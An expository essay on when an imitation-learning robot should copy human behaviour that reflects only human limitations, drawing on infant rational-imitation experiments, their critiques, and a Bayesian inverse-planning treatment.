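# When a learner should copy human behaviour that only reflects human limitations

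## The question, and the terms it needs

In imitation learning, a demonstrator teaches a skill by performing a task, and a learner observes and then acts. Infants learn this way. Robots increasingly do too, since, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out, it can be easier or safer to demonstrate a task than to program it precisely or express its purpose as a mathematical function. But what people do depends partly on what they value and partly on what they are able to do. They tire, overlook things and have only two hands. Some of what a learner observes therefore reflects the demonstrator's purposes and some reflects only her limits, and the learner isn't told which is which. The roboticists Cynthia Breazeal and Brian Scassellati asked in 2002, "How does a robot know what to imitate?" *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, by the developmental psychologist György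 Gergely, takes up their question and looks to one-year-olds for part of an answer.

Suppose a woman with her right arm in a sling clears the table after dinner. She carries one plate at a time to the kitchen and sits down for five minutes halfway through. She washes one old cup by hand, although the dishwasher is free and she is putting the plates in it. A household robot with two working arms watches her, and it will do the job tomorrow evening. Which parts of her behaviour should it copy?

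Suppose that with two good arms she would carry the plates in a stack and would not need to rest, though the robot cannot see this. Carrying the plates one at a time and stopping to rest are then artifacts, which are features of behaviour that exist because of a constraint and would disappear without it. A constraint is anything that limits what the demonstrator can do, see, know or work out. Washing the cup by hand is not an artifact, because she would do it even without the sling, since the dishwasher would strip the cup's painted rim.

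The robot has observed only one evening, and other explanations fit what it saw. The plates may be heirlooms that she never stacks. She may have sat down to talk to a guest. Or the cup may be dishwasher-safe and she wrongly believes it isn't, in which case washing it by hand is an artifact after all, because it comes from a false belief.

Robots do learn from scenes much like this one. Technology firms train humanoid robots for housework on footage of people repeating the same chores, according to Marketplace's *How to train your humanoid robot* (2025). In *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) taught a humanoid from recordings of people with no robot present, and needed an extra processing step to account for the differences between human and robot bodies.

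### Kinds of constraint

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) broadly distinguishes extrinsic constraints, which come from the environment, from intrinsic constraints, which come from the agent's limited capacity to make good decisions. Finer categories are useful because a learner detects each kind of constraint from different evidence.

Some constraints lie in the situation, as when a chair blocks the short way to the kitchen and the woman walks round it. Others, like the sling, are constraints of the body. The chair and the sling are easy cases because anyone in the room can see them.

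When a demonstrator steers a machine instead of using her own hands, the control interface adds its own limits. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team describes an operator whose video lags behind the robot arm. The operator notices an overshoot only after it has happened, waits for the video to catch up and then corrects. The grasp succeeds, but the recording contains a pause and a correction that the task didn't require.

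Constraints on what a person knows are harder to see. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping and misses a cheaper packet nearby that contains more. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. The machine-learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed will take the trip as a sign that they wanted a walk.

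People also have limited time and computing power for thought. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube need around 50 moves, while no scrambled cube requires more than 20. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) explains that people rely on memorised sequences and intermediate goals that fit inside one brain, while the shortest solutions are stored in a gigantic lookup table. A machine that holds the table does not need 50 moves to solve the cube.

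Finally, fatigue changes behaviour during a session. *FieldGen* (2025), which proposes a way to collect robot data with less human steering, reports that people who steer robots for hours tire mentally and slip into stereotyped movements without noticing.

These constraints also affect one another, as Griffiths observes of limits on time, computation and communication. Because the woman can use only one arm, she makes more trips, which tire her, so she sits down. Her rest is therefore an indirect result of the sling. A learner that accounted for the sling when interpreting how she carried the plates, but not when interpreting why she sat down, would still misunderstand her behaviour that evening.

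### The learner has limits too

Even if the robot knows that the demonstrator carried one plate at a time because of her sling, it must still compare her constraints with its own to decide how many plates to carry. A robot with one gripper should also carry one plate at a time, even if it had never seen her.

So the learner has to compare what the demonstrator did with what she would have done without her constraint, and her constraints with the learner's own. Gergely credits infants with something like both comparisons, based on an experiment in which 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light with her forehead. The infants, whose own hands were free throughout, copied her far more often when her hands were free than when they were occupied.

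In robotics, a human demonstrator's body can be more limited than the robot's or less limited. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* notes that a policy that is optimal for the expert may not suit a learner with a different shape or different abilities. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) speeds up slow robot demonstrations to a human pace, and then has to account for the chance that this pace exceeds the robot's limits on speed, acceleration or torque. *FeasibleCap* (2026) addresses the mismatch during recording. Its demonstrators use a handheld gripper, and the system warns them by sight and touch when the target robot could not perform a motion, so that they correct it immediately. Because the demonstrator then moves under the robot's constraints as well as her own, the recording is easier for the robot to use but a poorer guide to how she would otherwise have moved.

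On the wider question of when machines should share human traits, Griffiths's rule of thumb is that they should when they face the same constraints as people. This covers the robot with one gripper, but it doesn't address whether a robot with two arms might have some other reason to hold back.

### Four ways of learning from the same evening

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in each situation. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict and repeat the demonstrator's actions. In the version set out in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, each recorded action a adds a penalty of −log π(a | h, g), where π(a | h, g) is the probability the policy gave to that action, given the observations h and the task g. Training minimises the average penalty. Suppose a policy gives probability 0.9 to lifting a stack and 0.1 to lifting one plate.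 If the recorded action is lifting one plate, the penalty is 2.3. With the probabilities reversed, it is about 0.1, so training makes the policy more likely to lift single plates, whatever the woman's reason for doing so. The cloned robot leaves one arm idle, stops halfway and washes the cup by hand. It is right to wash the cup by hand, and it also learns details that nobody would have thought to write down, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example given in *Physical AI*. But it hasn't learned the reasons for any of these actions, so it has little to guide it when the table looks different.

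Emulation pursues the same goal by the learner's own means, whereas imitation copies the way something was done. Gergely traces the contrast to the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who used it to distinguish apes, which try actions they already know until they get the result, from children, who reproduce the method. An emulating robot carries the plates in stacks, doesn't stop to rest, and puts the cup in the dishwasher. This removes both artifacts, but the dishwasher also strips the cup's painted rim. Had the robot recorded the goal as "clean dishes, and the old cup unharmed", emulation would have served the woman well. Emulation is only as good as the learner's description of the goal, so the learner needs a source for that description.

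A reward function is a numerical description of how good each outcome or action is for an agent. Inverse reinforcement learning takes observed behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* illustrates the difference from cloning with a drive across a city. A cloned driver learns to turn right at a particular junction, while inverse reinforcement learning can learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which also applies to streets the expert never used. At the dinner table, the learner could reason that something about the cup must matter to her, because she spent time washing it by hand when the dishwasher was free. But if the learner assumes that she could have lifted a stack of plates, it will mistake her carrying them one at a time for a liking for small loads. Steinhardt and Evans describe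 the general problem, which is that if a learner assumes people can take an action they cannot take, they will seem to place a high value on not taking it. Behaviour alone also doesn't determine the reward function. A function that is zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it fits any behaviour, and a mathematical result shows that even a complete record of what someone does is not enough to separate her values from her limitations.

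In learning from preference ratings, people judge behaviour instead of performing it. A rater sees two clips of the robot at work and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer, and then train the policy to score well on it. The woman can prefer the clip with the stacked plates even though she could not have carried them herself, so her sling need not affect her rating. Ratings are instead limited by the rater's judgement. A stranger who rates the clips knows nothing about the cup and may mark the robot down for wasting time at the sink. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ratings vary with expertise, fatigue and the design of the rating screen, and do not express one stable human preference. For written answers, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025)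 suggests that tired or unmotivated raters may fall back on the rule that longer is better, which the reward model then learns. The usual check, which compares the reward model with ratings held back from training, may miss such errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if the held-back ratings come from the same strained raters, they share the distortion.

### Two errors

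A learner can copy an artifact, adopting a feature that only a constraint produced, as the robot does if it keeps carrying plates one at a time. It can also discard a value, dropping something the demonstrator would have kept, because the learner mistook it for the effect of a constraint. The robot does this if it decides that she used the sink only because she could not pull out the dishwasher rack with one hand.

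In both cases the robot has misjudged what she could have done. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, study this with a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. The user steers it by joystick and cannot keep the cup level, so some coffee spills, and the robot has to infer whether the user meant to tilt the cup. Their analysis assumes a person who always picks the best option she has, and it also applies to the plates. There, the robot might consider two reward functions, one that favours small loads and one that favours large ones. If it believes that she could have carried a stack, her choice of a single plate rules out the reward for large loads, and the robot becomes wrongly certain that she prefers small ones. If it believes that one plate was all she could manage, her choice fits both reward functions equally well and the robot is as uncertain as before. Jonnavittula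 and Losey prove that, in the worst case, a robot learns the wrong reward if it overestimates a person's abilities and learns nothing if it underestimates them.

They conclude that robots should lean towards underestimating. This seems right for the coffee, but less clearly so for the cup. A robot that has learned nothing still has to do something with the cup, and how safe that is depends on its default. If the default is the quickest method, the cup goes into the dishwasher.

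Neither error is worse in general, because the harm varies too much from case to case. Handling plates one at a time wastes a few minutes every evening, but the woman can see it happening and complain. A single wash permanently removes the painted rim. Copying can also be the worse error. A robot that copies the spilling of hot coffee is dangerous, while one that ignores her habit of folding the dishcloth in thirds does her little harm. Using simulations and proofs, Freedman and colleagues similarly found that some wrong assumptions about what a person could have chosen do no harm on average, while others lead the robot towards the opposite of the true reward.

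### Three answers

The robot has to decide separately how to treat each feature of the evening, since the treatment that suits the plates would be wrong for the cup. It can copy the act, as it should with the hand-washing, or pursue only the goal, which suits the plates and the rest. It can also deliberately keep a restriction that it knows comes from a limit it does not share.

That last answer is easy to confuse with plain copying. Suppose the robot could cross the kitchen at three times the woman's speed but keeps to her pace because she is walking about with one arm in a sling and wants to be able to see what it is about to do and stop it. On the first evening, nobody could tell it from a robot that had cloned her slowness. But when she leaves the room, the first robot can speed up, while the clone keeps moving at her pace.

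## What infants copy when a demonstrator's hands are occupied

Gergely's view that infants take a demonstrator's constraints into account is based largely on one task, which the developmental psychologist Andrew Meltzoff introduced in 1988. Fourteen-month-olds watched an adult lean forward from the waist and touch the top of a box with the forehead, which made the box light up. A week later they got to play with the box. Eight of the twelve infants who had seen the demonstration used their own heads, and none of those who had not seen it did. Meltzoff concluded that infants remember how someone did something and copy the method along with the result.

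Gergely found this puzzling, because pressing the box with a hand is easier and his own earlier experiments suggested that one-year-olds expect others to act efficiently. Perhaps the infants saw that the adult's hands were free and supposed that using the head had some advantage. If so, they should copy less when the adult's hands were busy.

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, tested the idea on 27 infants. An adult pretended to be cold and asked for a blanket. For 13 infants she hung it over her shoulders and left her hands visible, and for the other 14 she held it closed with both hands. She then lit a touch-sensitive lamp with her forehead three times. The infants came back a week later and had 20 seconds with the lamp. Observers who did not know which demonstration an infant had seen counted any attempt that brought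 the infant's head within ten centimetres of the lamp.

Nine of the 13 infants who saw free hands copied the head touch, as did three of the 14 who saw the hands hold the blanket. These counts come from a later lecture by Gergely. The 2001 paper gives 75% and 27%, but those percentages are probably a mistake, because the chi-square value it reports, 6.238, is exactly what the lecture's counts produce. The samples were small. If two more infants in the blanket group had copied the head touch, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold.

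Every infant in both groups also pressed the lamp by hand. At least nine of the twelve who used their heads had already lit it the easy way, with their hands, so they can't have copied the awkward method merely to turn on the light. Gergely suggests that they wanted to find out what the head could be used for. Another possible motive, discussed in the 2001 paper, is social. The same adult sat across the table, and the infants may have been reminding her of her funny trick.

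Gergely and his co-authors called this pattern rational imitation, which means copying an unusual action only when no constraint on the demonstrator explains it. In the kitchen example, the head touch with hands occupied by the blanket is like carrying the plates one at a time, while the head touch with both hands free is like washing the cup at the sink when the dishwasher was available.

### Goal, means and constraint

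The experiment drew on an earlier theory by Gergely and the psychologist Gergely Csibra, who had proposed that one-year-olds take a "teleological stance" towards what they see others do. An infant who takes this stance relates an agent's goal, the means the agent uses, and the situational constraints, which are the physical facts that limit what the agent can do. These are connected by the principle of rational action, which is that an agent reaches its goal by the most efficient means the constraints allow. An infant who knows any two can therefore work out the third.

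The evidence comes from animated shapes. The experimenters repeatedly showed 12-month-olds a short film until the infants lost interest, then showed them a changed version and measured how long they looked. Longer looking counts as a sign that the infants expected something else.

In the obstacle study, infants watched a film in which a small circle jumped over a block and touched a large circle on the other side. They then saw two new films without the block. In one, the small circle jumped as before, and in the other it went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times, and the straight path did not revive their interest. A control group had first watched the same jump with the block standing behind the small circle, out of its way. These infants looked equally long at both new films. The jump had never made sense to them as a way of reaching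 the large circle, so they had no reason to expect either path once the block was gone.

Another study tested whether infants infer a constraint that they cannot see. The small circle jumped towards the large one, but a screen hid the space beneath the jump. When the screen lifted, infants looked longer if there was nothing behind it than if there was a block. They seem to have inferred from the jump that something was in the way. The household robot would need to make the same inference if a shawl hid the woman's sling. A companion study hid the goal instead. A small ball slipped through a narrow gap, and a large ball following it had to go round. The infants apparently took this for a chase, since they looked longer when the large ball later rolled past the small one than when it caught it.

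The psychologist Paul Harris objected that in all these films the efficient route was also the shortest, so infants might simply expect shapes to take the shortest path. Csibra, Gergely and colleagues responded with a study in which the shortest route could take more effort than a longer one. A rectangle crawled like a worm towards a circle behind a wall. It always went through a gap on the direct line, and when the gap was narrow it had to squeeze. Then the wall had another gap, which was wide but further away. Infants who had previously seen a wall with no other way through looked longer when the rectangle kept squeezing through the narrow gap than when it took the easy detour. They therefore seem to have expected it to save effort, even if that meant travelling further.

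A control group in this study had seen the rectangle squeeze through the gap even though part of the wall was missing and it could have gone round. These infants showed the opposite pattern, looking longer when the rectangle took the easy detour. Gergely suggests that they may have credited the rectangle with a lasting disposition, such as a liking for the direct route, or assumed that it had a good reason they could not see. He compares them to the infants who saw the adult leave her free hands unused. In both cases an agent passed up an easier option, and the infants treated its choice as one that would still apply when the situation changed.

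The evidence for the stance has weaknesses. Gergely's reference for the squeezing study is a conference poster from 1998. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, point out that an infant can pass a looking-time test just by noticing that agents with a goal don't usually make detours, without understanding why. The age at which the expectation appears is also uncertain. The 2001 paper reports it at nine months but not at six, while Schwier and colleagues cite some positive results at six and a half months. There is little evidence from still younger infants. Liu and Almeida gathered looking-time data from infants aged two to four months in *Knowing before doing*, but all their data on constraints (264 infants in twelve conditions) come from two papers.

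The teleological stance explains actions using facts about the scene, without considering the person's beliefs. Gergely leaves beliefs out deliberately, because one-year-olds may not yet be able to think about what others believe. But this limits which actions the stance can explain. Someone who walks to a closed café, believing it is open, is not taking an efficient route to coffee given the facts. A learner using only the teleological stance would either fail to make sense of the trip or have to invent another goal for it.

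### Comparing two sets of constraints

In Gergely's account, infants interpret an action and decide whether to copy it by judging it first against the adult's constraints and then against their own, so an infant with no blanket to hold can use a hand instead of copying the head touch.

Older children also drop a method when they have an easier one. In a study by Harold Bekkering and colleagues that Gergely cites, an adult touched one of her ears and asked children aged three to six to copy her. When she reached across her body to do it, the children nearly always touched the correct ear, but very often used the hand on the same side as that ear.

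However, the head-touch experiments support only half of the double comparison. The experimenters varied the adult's constraints, but the infants' hands were free in every condition. An infant who uses her hands unless something suggests otherwise would produce the same results without considering her own situation. A direct test would give some infants a reason to keep holding something while they played with the lamp.

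In 2003 Gergely presented these results to roboticists in a keynote lecture at a conference on epigenetic robotics, a field that tries to build robots that develop skills somewhat as children do. Researchers in the field had worked hard on the correspondence problem, which is how to translate a movement a robot sees into commands for its own motors. Gergely argued that solving this problem would enable a robot to imitate, but not to determine when it should. He compared the outcome to a disorder in which patients with damage to the front of the brain cannot stop themselves copying an experimenter's gestures.

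He recommended that engineers explicitly build the concepts of goals, constraints and efficiency into the robot, as a system that decides which actions to imitate and which goals to emulate. Behaviour cloning builds in none of these concepts. He doubted that a neural network could match the infants' behaviour without some form of them, but he thought it was worth trying and that experiments should settle the question.

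### Posture instead of reasoning

If infants do not reason about the blanket, they are a weaker model for robots than Gergely supposed. In two 2011 papers, Markus Paulus and colleagues, including Bekkering, who had helped run the original experiment, proposed a simpler explanation based on motor resonance, in which seeing a movement activates the infant's own motor programme for it, provided that the infant can make the movement in the same way. A 14-month-old who bends down to a lamp has to prop herself on the table with her hands. The adult with free hands had also rested them on the table, but the adult clutching a blanket had not. Infants might therefore copy the first adult but not the second because of posture alone.

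To separate the two explanations, Paulus and colleagues varied the adult's posture independently of whether her hands were free. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) summarises the results. When the adult held a ball in each hand but rested her hands on the table, infants often copied the head touch, even though her hands were occupied. They copied it less often when she held her free hands in the air, or when a large button kept the blanket closed and her hands hung free beneath it. In a further experiment, Paulus and colleagues mounted the lamp so that infants could lean towards it without propping themselves up, and the difference between the conditions disappeared.

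Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply to the later of the two 2011 papers. They doubt that infants know what a button does, so an adult with her hands under a buttoned blanket may look to them just like an adult who is holding it shut. The adult did show beforehand that her hands were free, for instance by moving her chair, but the infants may not have connected that with the head touch.

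They raise a similar doubt about a condition whose result seemed especially hard for rational imitation to explain. The adult, again in her buttoned blanket, pressed the lamp with her hand and nothing happened, then pressed it with her head and it lit. Infants who had seen that only the head worked still copied the head press less often than infants in the original free-hands condition. But the experimenters had switched the lamp off before handing it over, so infants who tried it by hand may have decided it was broken.

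These replies are somewhat persuasive about the button result, but they don't address the results with the balls or the raised hands, which come from the other paper. The raised-hands result is especially hard for rational imitation to explain, because the infants could see that nothing was occupying the demonstrator's hands.

### A distracting blanket

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket distracted the infants. An adult wrapped to the chin looks strange, and infants who are staring at the blanket may notice less of what she does with her head and so copy less of it.

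A later study first repeated the original conditions and got the original result. Ten of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 4 of 14 did when she held the blanket. In a new condition, she wrapped herself in the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played with the infant throughout without using her hands, first by kicking a ball and later with help from the parent. By the time she turned to the lamp, the infant was used to the blanket. If infants discount actions that a constraint explains, they should have copied her as rarely as before, or even less, because they had had five minutes to notice that her hands were unavailable. Instead, 11 of 15 copied her.

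This result counts most strongly against rational imitation. Motor resonance does not predict it either, since the adult's hands were not on the table. The reverse manipulation worked less well. When the adult's hands were free but two red smiley faces stood beside the lamp, 8 of 15 infants copied her, a rate between those in the original conditions and not significantly different from either.

Beisert and colleagues conclude that their findings rule out rational imitation, but that conclusion is too strong. In the original experiment, 11 infants who saw the adult hold the blanket did not copy her, and 6 of these pointed at her when they returned a week later, often smiling or giggling. Gergely, Bekkering and Király took this to mean that the infants remembered the head touch and chose not to copy it, though the infants may have been remembering the blanket. The five minutes of play in Beisert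 and colleagues' experiment could also have taught infants more than what the blanket looked like. If an adult kicks a ball around without ever putting the blanket down, she may seem to be playing a game of not using her hands, with the head touch as part of it. Separating this explanation from distraction would take an experiment in which infants get used to the blanket without watching anyone play in it.

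### Whether the adult is teaching

In *Beyond rational imitation* (2013), Gergely himself, with Király and Csibra, conceded that the original explanation was close to unfalsifiable. Infants who did not copy the head touch were taken to be applying the principle of rational action, but so were infants who did copy it, on the grounds that they must have assumed a hidden reason for it.

Their new explanation starts from how the adult engaged the infant, calling the infant by name and making eye contact between head touches. According to Csibra and Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy, infants take such signals to mean that someone is about to show them something worth knowing, and then look for what is new and relevant in the demonstration. If the adult is holding a blanket, that explains why she uses her head, and the infant learns that touching the lamp lights it. If her hands are free, her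 use of her head is still unexplained, so the infant concludes that this is how one is supposed to operate this kind of lamp, even if it is not the easiest way.

To test this, Király and colleagues ran the experiment both with the teaching signals, where the adult addressed the infant as before, and without them. In the version without them, the infant played with a parent on the floor, about two metres from the table, while the adult came in, ignored them both and lit the lamp with her head. A buzzer drew the infant's attention, and a hidden light signalled to the adult when the infant was watching, so she never had to look. When the adult addressed the infants, 11 of 17 copied her when her hands were free and 4 of 17 when they were occupied. When she ignored them, the figures were 5 of 17 and 8 of 18, which is not a reliable difference.

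The infants who were ignored did not copy much less overall: 13 of 35 used their heads, against 15 of 34 of those whom the adult addressed. But being addressed changed whether the adult's hands made a difference. Posture and distraction, the two simpler explanations, do not easily account for this, because the adult's posture and blanket were the same in both versions and should have produced the same gap in each. The infants who copied her also watched the demonstration for about as long as those who did not, an average of 34.4 seconds against 34.1. This does not quite rule out distraction, because infants could have spent most of that time looking at the blanket.

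The way the infants touched the lamp also counts against motor resonance. Of the 28 who used their heads, only three began with the forehead. Ten began with the mouth, and others with the nose or a cheek. They seem to have copied the general idea of using the head and worked out the details for themselves, so even this imitation involved some emulation. About a third of them never managed to light the lamp with their heads, whereas the hand always worked.

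The two versions also differed in how far away the infants sat and in whether the adult was in the room when they got the lamp. A follow-up tested whether her presence mattered. A week after a demonstration with free hands and teaching signals, 9 of 13 infants copied the head touch when she was present and 9 of 18 when she was absent. The difference is not significant, but groups this small would reveal only a large one. In the same follow-up, she made the movement but stopped two centimetres short of the lamp, which stayed dark, and only 1 of 14 infants copied her. Teaching signals alone are evidently not enough, and the action also has to achieve something.

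*The development of social learning*, a review, also reports that infants of 15 to 18 months imitate more when an actor demonstrates something to them than when the actor addresses nobody. Who addresses them may matter too. In *The Propensity to Learn Shared Cultural Knowledge from Social Group Members*, Altınok, Király and Gergely had a Hungarian speaker or a Turkish speaker tell a story to 18-month-olds from Hungarian-speaking homes. The speaker then lit the lamp with their head, with both hands resting in view on the table. Thirteen of 16 infants copied the Hungarian speaker and 4 of 16 copied the Turkish speaker, so free hands alone do not make infants copy. An earlier study of 19-month-olds by Lauren Howard and colleagues found such a preference when the speakers appeared on video, but not when they were in the room.

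When the demonstrator's situation doesn't explain the use of the head, the infant on the original account thinks that the head must work better in some way, while on the newer account she thinks that this is how people do it, which can be worth learning even if it works worse. In older children the same readiness may lead to over-imitation, the copying of steps that visibly do nothing towards the goal. But Király and colleagues keep the original claim that infants set aside whatever the demonstrator's situation explains. The woman in the kitchen would give the robot better evidence about the cup if she caught its attention before walking to the sink than if she washed the cup unaware that it was watching.

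### When the difference does not appear

Heimann and colleagues expected to find rational imitation but did not. They tested 30 children averaging 16.6 months old in a laboratory, and 33 averaging 13.3 months at home or in day care. Across both groups, 46% of children copied the head touch whether the adult's hands were visible (12 of 26) or covered by the blanket (17 of 37). Only 2 of the 41 children who saw no demonstration touched the lamp with their heads, so the children who copied had clearly learned the action from the adult.

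A rough 95% interval for the difference between the conditions extends about 25 percentage points either way, which allows a modest effect but excludes the 48-point gap in the original experiment. The result doesn't support the distraction explanation either. Half of the younger children in the visible-hands condition saw the adult wrapped in the blanket with only her hands showing, and they copied her no less than the rest, though these subgroups were tiny.

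The procedure differed from the original in that the adult put the blanket round herself without shivering or saying that she was cold. This difference may be decisive, because without a reason for her holding the blanket, the children may not have seen it as preventing her from using her hands. A 2009 study by Norbert Zmyj and colleagues is consistent with this. As Heimann and colleagues describe it, 12-month-olds copied selectively only when the experimenters had tied the adult's hands to the table, not when the hands were just covered. The tied hands needed no verbal explanation, presumably because the restraint was obvious. Nine-month-olds did not copy selectively even when the adult's hands were tied.

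Heimann's younger group had also explored the lamp before the demonstration. Király and colleagues cite evidence that infants who already know how to use an object do not adopt a less efficient method, even when someone is teaching it to them. This might explain a low rate of copying in the younger group, but the older children, who had not touched the lamp beforehand, also showed no difference between conditions.

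Three experiments kept both the pretence of cold and the teaching signals: the original, the repetition by Beisert and colleagues, and the version by Király and colleagues in which the adult addressed the infant. Across the three, 30 of 44 infants copied the action when the adult's hands were free, and 11 of 45 did when the hands were occupied. Adding Heimann's children brings the totals to 42 of 70 and 28 of 82. These totals are crude because ages, delays and procedures varied, but they suggest that the difference is real under the original script. They also suggest that it depends on details of the script that a theory of rational imitation should let us identify in advance.

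Several small teams have repeated the experiment, but there appears to be no published replication in which many laboratories follow one procedure and pool their data. A replication of that kind has cast doubt on another well-known finding, that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who gets in its way. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025) reported evidence against this preference and suggested that the effect is weaker than earlier estimates, does not exist, or develops later than thought.

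### Younger infants, apes and dogs

Most of the dispute concerns lamps and blankets, so experiments without either are especially useful. Schwier and colleagues showed 32 infants aged 12 months a toy dog and a cardboard house with a door and a chimney. An adult walked the dog up to the door, paused, and then made it leap into the house through the chimney. The door was locked for half the infants and open for the other half. The infants were then given the dog, always with the door open. Thirteen of the 16 infants who had seen the open door used the chimney, compared with 7 of the 16 who had seen the locked door.

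Posture cannot explain this difference, since the infants only had to move a toy by hand, and neither can a strange blanket. The adult also tapped on the door and drew attention to it in both conditions. The result is therefore better evidence that infants reason about constraints than most of the head-touch studies. But it came almost entirely from the infants' second attempt, after they had seen the demonstration again. There was no significant difference on the first attempt. Schwier and colleagues think that infants see the adult as choosing one plan over another, whereas Gergely's explanation would require infants to consider only the goal, the action and the door.

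Chimpanzees seem to show the pattern too, which complicates Tomasello's contrast between apes that emulate and children who imitate. According to the review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality*, chimpanzees turned on a light in the unusual way an experimenter had shown them, but only when the experimenter's hands had been free. The same review mentions a case in which wild chimpanzees did copy a behaviour that reflected a limitation. A chimpanzee whose hands a snare had almost completely disabled developed an odd technique for scratching itself. Others with sound hands took it up, mainly those that spent a lot of time with the injured animal, and apparently because of that contact.

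*Popperian Dogs* (Huber, 2026), a review of reasoning in dogs, describes an experiment in which dogs watched a trained dog pull a rod with its paw. Dogs prefer to pull the rod with their mouths, and they did so when the demonstrator had a ball in its mouth, but they copied the paw action when its mouth was empty. Huber regards this as selective imitation based at least partly on efficiency, and leaves open whether the dogs attribute any thoughts to the demonstrator or simply take account of the action, the goal and the ball.

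Beisert and colleagues argue instead that if dogs behave like 14-month-olds in this task, it may not require much reasoning from either. They cite a 2011 paper by Juliane Kaminski and colleagues that had already offered a simpler interpretation of the dogs' behaviour. The ball in the demonstrator's mouth may have drawn the dogs' attention, as the blanket may have drawn the infants'.

### The inference without the infants

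The inference that Gergely credited to infants and dogs is sound for any observer, whatever infants and dogs are actually doing. Suppose the learner wants to know whether there is some reason to use the head rather than the hands. As with the plates carried one at a time, the adult's choice is informative only if she had an alternative. Her use of her head is therefore evidence of such a reason when her hands are free, but not when they are holding the blanket. A designer can build this reasoning into a robot and use probabilities to decide how much each observation should count.

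This reasoning assumes that the demonstrator would normally take the easier way and that the learner knows which ways were open to her. It can be hard to establish which ways were open. The adult with the blanket could have let go of it. Her hands were occupied only because she wanted, or pretended to want, to stay warm, so the constraint itself resulted from a preference.

What occupies the demonstrator's hands does not affect how the infant should light the lamp, because the infant is not cold and has no blanket to hold. It would matter in the kitchen if the woman had two good arms and carried the plates one at a time because she was rocking a pram with her other hand. The robot could still carry a stack, since the small loads would only reflect her occupied hand, but she would want somebody to keep rocking the pram.

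## Working out how much of an action was choice and how much was constraint

Inverse planning is the standard way to put probabilities on this reasoning. A planning model predicts how a person will act, given what she wants and what she is able to do. Inverse planning runs the model backwards, inferring what she probably wanted from how she acted. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) follows the teleological stance and keeps its three elements: a goal, an action and the agent's surroundings.

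Their observer knows the surroundings and works out the goal. The household robot may have to work out the constraint too, so it needs a slightly wider version of their rule:

P(R, C | a) ∝ P(a | R, C) × P(R) × P(C)

Here a is the action the robot saw, R is a reward function the woman might have, and C is a constraint she might be under. The priors P(R) and P(C) are the probabilities the robot gave to that reward and that constraint before it saw the action. P(a | R, C) is the probability that a person with that reward and constraint would act as she did. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot calculates the right-hand side for every combination of reward and constraint, then divides each result by the total to get the posteriors, its probabilities after seeing the action, which add up to one. Multiplying the two priors assumes that rewards and constraints are unrelated, which is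 a simplification, since people who hate the cold are more likely to be holding a blanket.

To calculate P(a | R, C), the robot needs a planner, which is the assumed process, with all its limits, that turns a person's reward function into a policy. The usual choice is a Boltzmann-rational planner, which takes better actions more often but not always:

P(a | R, C) = exp(β R(a)) / Σ exp(β R(a′)), with the sum over every action a′ that C leaves open

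R(a) is the value of action a to the person. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks the best action. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she comes closer to choosing the best action every time. Any action the constraint rules out has probability zero and is left out of the sum. An earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe), uses the formula this way for agents in a maze, who can step in any compass direction except into an obstacle.

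Suppose that β is 1 and that a stack of plates is worth 2 units more to the woman than a single plate. With two good arms, she would carry a single plate with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2)), or about 0.12, so seeing her do it would be strong evidence against that reward. With her arm in the sling, the single plate is the only action left in the sum, so the top and bottom of the fraction are identical and the probability is 1 whatever she prefers. The robot therefore learns nothing about her reward from seeing her carry one plate.

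### The head touch in numbers

The same calculation works for the infant watching an adult light a lamp with her forehead. Suppose the infant begins by giving a probability of 0.1 to the idea that using the head has some advantage. If it has, an adult with free hands uses her head with probability 0.9, and if it has not, with probability 0.05. (With β at 1, this means that the head is worth 2.2 units more than the hand in the first case and 2.9 less in the second.)

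When the adult's hands are free and she uses her head, the infant compares 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 with 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The posterior probability of an advantage is 0.09 / 0.135, or 0.67. When a blanket occupies her hands, she uses her head whether or not doing so has an advantage. The infant then compares 0.1 × 1 with 0.9 × 1, and the posterior stays at 0.1.

The inputs are assumptions, so the slight resemblance between these figures and the infants' copying rates means nothing. With a prior of 0.01, the free-hands posterior would be only 0.15. The calculation also treats the demonstration as one decision, although the adult touched the lamp three times. Counting the touches as three independent choices would give 0.998, but that would be a mistake if she had decided once how to light the lamp and then repeated herself.

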